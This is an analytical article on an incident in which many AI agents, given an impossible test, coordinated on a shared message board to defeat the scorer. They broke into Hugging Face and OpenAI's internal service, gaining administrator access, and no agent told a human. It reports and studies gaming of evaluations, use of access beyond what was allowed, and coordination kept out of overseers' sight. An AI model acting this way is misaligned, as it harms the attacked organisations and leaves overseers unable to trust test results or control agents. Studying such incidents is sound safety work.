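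The agents' behaviour looks more cooperative than their reasons for it. They usually shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. METR did not notice any agents free-riding, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly, but they did prefer work that would also help them. Separate agents that cared only about their own scores would have had good reason to let others do the general research.

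Some agents also ran experiments that could end their own runs. In one project, agents tried to learn how the scorer worked. Because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answers, it had to leave something behind that would report to the board afterward. A dozen or more agents helped one volunteer prepare, and the volunteer's experiment revealed part of how the scorer ran.

The agents often gave up little in these sacrifices. Many believed that the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen the flag, and recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left. A single agent in charge of all the runs would have used up the least valuable ones first. Self-interested agents would also have been most willing to give up those runs, so the pattern fits both explanations.

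Agents with something to lose are more informative. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried that an experiment would forfeit its chance, but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects might be near zero anyway. Another promised to take part and later asked for a two-hour delay. After a third agent reminded it of its commitment, it cited fairness and the value to many others as reasons to go ahead, so self-interest alone doesn't explain its decision. Its reasoning suggests that it did go ahead, though METR could not confirm this.

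The agent that had proposed the reporting experiment, by contrast, called it off. As its own submission approached, it planned an ambitious version, then estimated that this would help it in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of spoiling its score. If it had valued every other agent's success as much as its own, and 300 others could have used the result, a 20% risk to its run would have been worth taking as long as the result raised each of their chances by more than about 0.07 percentage points. But the agent also thought the board already had enough evidence on the main question, so it may have judged the result nearly worthless to everyone.

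Nobody has published a goal-directedness score for this group, but the record would allow a rough one. An analyst could predict each agent's next project in two ways, first from its own task, its remaining budget and whether it thought itself disqualified, and then from what the group's projects lacked at that moment. The analyst could then compare the two sets of predictions on agents left out of the fitting. The cases above suggest that knowing the group's needs would improve predictions based on the agent's own situation, but not that it could replace them.

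### What happened when agents stopped

Disturbance tests check whether the remaining agents make up for a lost member, as some of these agents did. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a new agent with the same impossible task and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent later directed hundreds of agents.

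A smaller case is clearer. One agent was in charge of a shared file its team needed, and only that agent was supposed to change it. The file disappeared and the agent did not respond. A teammate with a copy weighed the rule against the loss of the file, looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file. When the missing agent came back, it thanked its teammate. The team had maintained both the file and its rule about who could change it.

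The reporting experiments were less resilient. After a first burst of attempts on the morning of 9 July, agents largely stopped trying them until the successor made the project a priority and assigned new agents to run it. A group that held the aim jointly would not have needed one member to revive it, unless the others had decided that the project could wait.

The largest disturbance came in the early hours of 12 July, when all 11 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators stopped. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, but the remaining agents kept cooperating. On 13 July they returned to OpenAI's internal service and gained administrator access to it, and an agent that had not been among the 11 became an important coordinator.

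The drop does not prove that the group depended on its coordinators, because a large fraction of the ordinary members stopped at the same moment and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to stop only the coordinators in one run and the same number of ordinary members in another, then compare how much each surviving agent did afterward.

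### Did the aims change with the circumstances?

The agents changed their methods quickly. Hundreds of them left other projects within hours of learning that an attack on Hugging Face could work. When one agent tried a risky experiment and never reported back, others warned the whole board not to repeat it. The successor hoped Hugging Face hosted the test's target programs. After the agents it sent to look found no sign of this, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

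METR found that many of the agents had no clear account of how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful. JAN183411, which made one of the main breakthroughs and became a leading coordinator, reasoned that old records might contain new ideas even if every attempt in them had failed, and that it had plenty of budget to spare. The link between action and goal is weaker here than for a warehouse team whose predicted orders minimise a penalty, and almost any break-in could count as progress toward a goal this loose.

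The clearest way to tell a goal from a habit is to change what the agents stand to gain, and nothing in the incident did that. An obvious test would have been to convince every agent on the board that the scorer checked only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass would then have submitted their flags and stopped, while agents that had come to value access or the group's projects for their own sake would have carried on.

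The agents' message board reappeared after it was erased, but nothing suggests that the old group rebuilt itself. Agents had been using the internal service to exchange messages in June. OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July, which erased that board, and a new one was running two days later. OpenAI had started new agents on 7 July. They were the same kind of model facing the same kind of problem, and they found the same solution again. The agent that founded the main new board did not know that others had set up a smaller one some five hours earlier.

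### Objections and vetoes

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. METR found that these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk.

An objection had its clearest effect when one agent found a way to email the owner of a restricted dataset and considered asking for access. It posted the idea and asked the other agents to consent or veto. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first dropped the plan. The second agent had probably taken part in the attack itself.

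Here a veto stopped an action on ethical grounds, but the investigators report no case in which an objection stopped a project or led the group to reconsider its aim. The veto system was also inconsistent. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another found that somebody had changed shared work it had asked everybody to leave alone, and set out to reverse the change.

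Agents that refused to take part dropped out of the effort, which could have made the group look more united than it was. The same selection effect may have operated in the simulated organisations of Shen and colleagues. Here it cannot have been very large, because over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, some saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the board instead.

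### The case for a collective agent

Press accounts quickly gave the group a single identity. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described agents that "built an organization" with a "sprawling hierarchy" and a new boss who assigned jobs. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, warns that such accounts turn many agents with different local reasons into one protagonist that wanted and decided things. The title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which 200 angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon before a shared transgression. Grinbaum argues that people like to give a group a founding moment of this kind, but that the agents' messages contain none.

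Grinbaum nevertheless thinks that something real emerged. He calls it the Board, as distinct from the message board where agents left messages. Nobody created the Board deliberately. Its projects and conventions outlasted the agents that started them, its members had different roles, and they treated its demands as reasons to act. His best example is the agent that asked for a delay and then kept its promise. At one point it wrote, "We should obey collective." He argues that explaining what it did requires knowing the commitments other agents had made and asked for, not just its original task.

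That argument shows that the agents should not be treated as 1,200 separate cases, but it does not show that the group had a goal. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which also constrain their participants, and a queue has no goal. He describes the result as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation", and notes that the Board had no stable membership and no unified decision procedure. On List and Pettit's account, the shared notes might count as representations of how things stood, but it is much harder to find anything that held group preferences distinct from those of the members.

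The behavioural definition of Jørgensen and colleagues requires only a single-agent model that keeps predicting the group's behaviour after interventions, not a decision procedure. Such a model might forecast the broad movement of effort from one project to the next, but it would do badly at predicting the duplicated work, the overwritten files and the agent that cancelled its own experiment. There are also no interventions to test it against.

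Anderson's article appeared on the same day as METR's report and so could not use it. He suggests that contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or that the swarm may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members. He also argues that such groups will tend to have ambitious goals, for three reasons. Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help and therefore to recruit. Within a group, agents have more reason to spread the more ambitious aims. And when something breaks groups up, the most persistent ones will remain.

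He considered the incident mixed evidence for this, partly because he believed that the agents only wanted the answers to their test. METR's finding strengthens the first step of his argument, because the agents had the answers and were looking for a way to defeat the scoring for everybody, a larger aim than any of them had started with. That aim still served the goal of passing the test, and the record up to 13 July shows no sign that the group moved on to an unrelated goal.

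### The case for many copies of one model

About 95% of the agents ran on the same research model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to that model. Many of them also faced the same problem, an impossible task with a tempting way to cheat. For both reasons, similar behavior was to be expected.

Agents also separately invented the same things: first the two message boards, then personal mailboxes, which two agents set up about five hours apart. Nobody used the first mailbox system, but other agents adopted the second. Newcomers understood messages too terse for a human reader to make much sense of. METR suggests this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

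Shared training could also explain why the agents were ready to help. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as assistants under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to others. An agent trained this way might treat an assignment on the board much as it would treat one from a legitimate coordinator. In its technical report, OpenAI plans to change its training and alignment checks and to strengthen network protection and monitoring, which is consistent with this explanation. Anderson adds that the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar but less serious case, in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. The cause is therefore probably not specific to one company.

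However, the agents divided the work and responded to one another's messages. Most of the agents on the board changed projects soon after others posted a discovery, teams agreed on who would do what, and a volunteer's failure changed what others were willing to try. Copies that merely acted alike would all have tried the same things, and a message from one would have made little difference to the rest. The common model explains why a group was likely to form and why it cooperated so easily, but not what the group did on a given day.

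### The case for a changing coalition

The successor's influence is some evidence that a few agents led the rest. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 10% over its whole active period. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Many agents passed part of their assignments on to others.

But its share had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, and it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 first asked on the board for login details, another agent found them, a third organised the early work, and JAN183411 coordinated much of what followed. Only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. This is strong evidence against a single controller using hundreds of agents as tools. If the agents formed a hierarchy, its leaders kept changing and most of the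 other agents joined without orders.

A coalition of similar agents explains more of the evidence than either of the other readings. The agents' interests overlapped, because a general way past the scorer would help nearly all of them, and they tended strongly to cooperate, probably because of their training. Agents with large budgets or useful discoveries temporarily became coordinators, and others replaced them when they stopped or the work moved elsewhere. A coalition also explains why agents sometimes hesitated over sacrifices, pressed one another to keep promises, or got in one another's way.

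The coalition could still have been becoming more unified. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted in another's name, agents began signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 were doing so by the end of that day. After the period that METR examined, a later group that rediscovered the board also began signing messages. Signatures made it easier for the group to follow agreed instructions, whatever its members wanted. METR could not tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' aims and how much distracted them.

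An experiment in a sealed environment, using models that are still available, could distinguish between the interpretations. Researchers would give some agents solvable tasks, stop only the coordinators in some runs, and in others tell all the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. They would need better containment than OpenAI had. Grinbaum argues that before running another experiment of this kind, researchers should explain to those it might harm why it is now justified.
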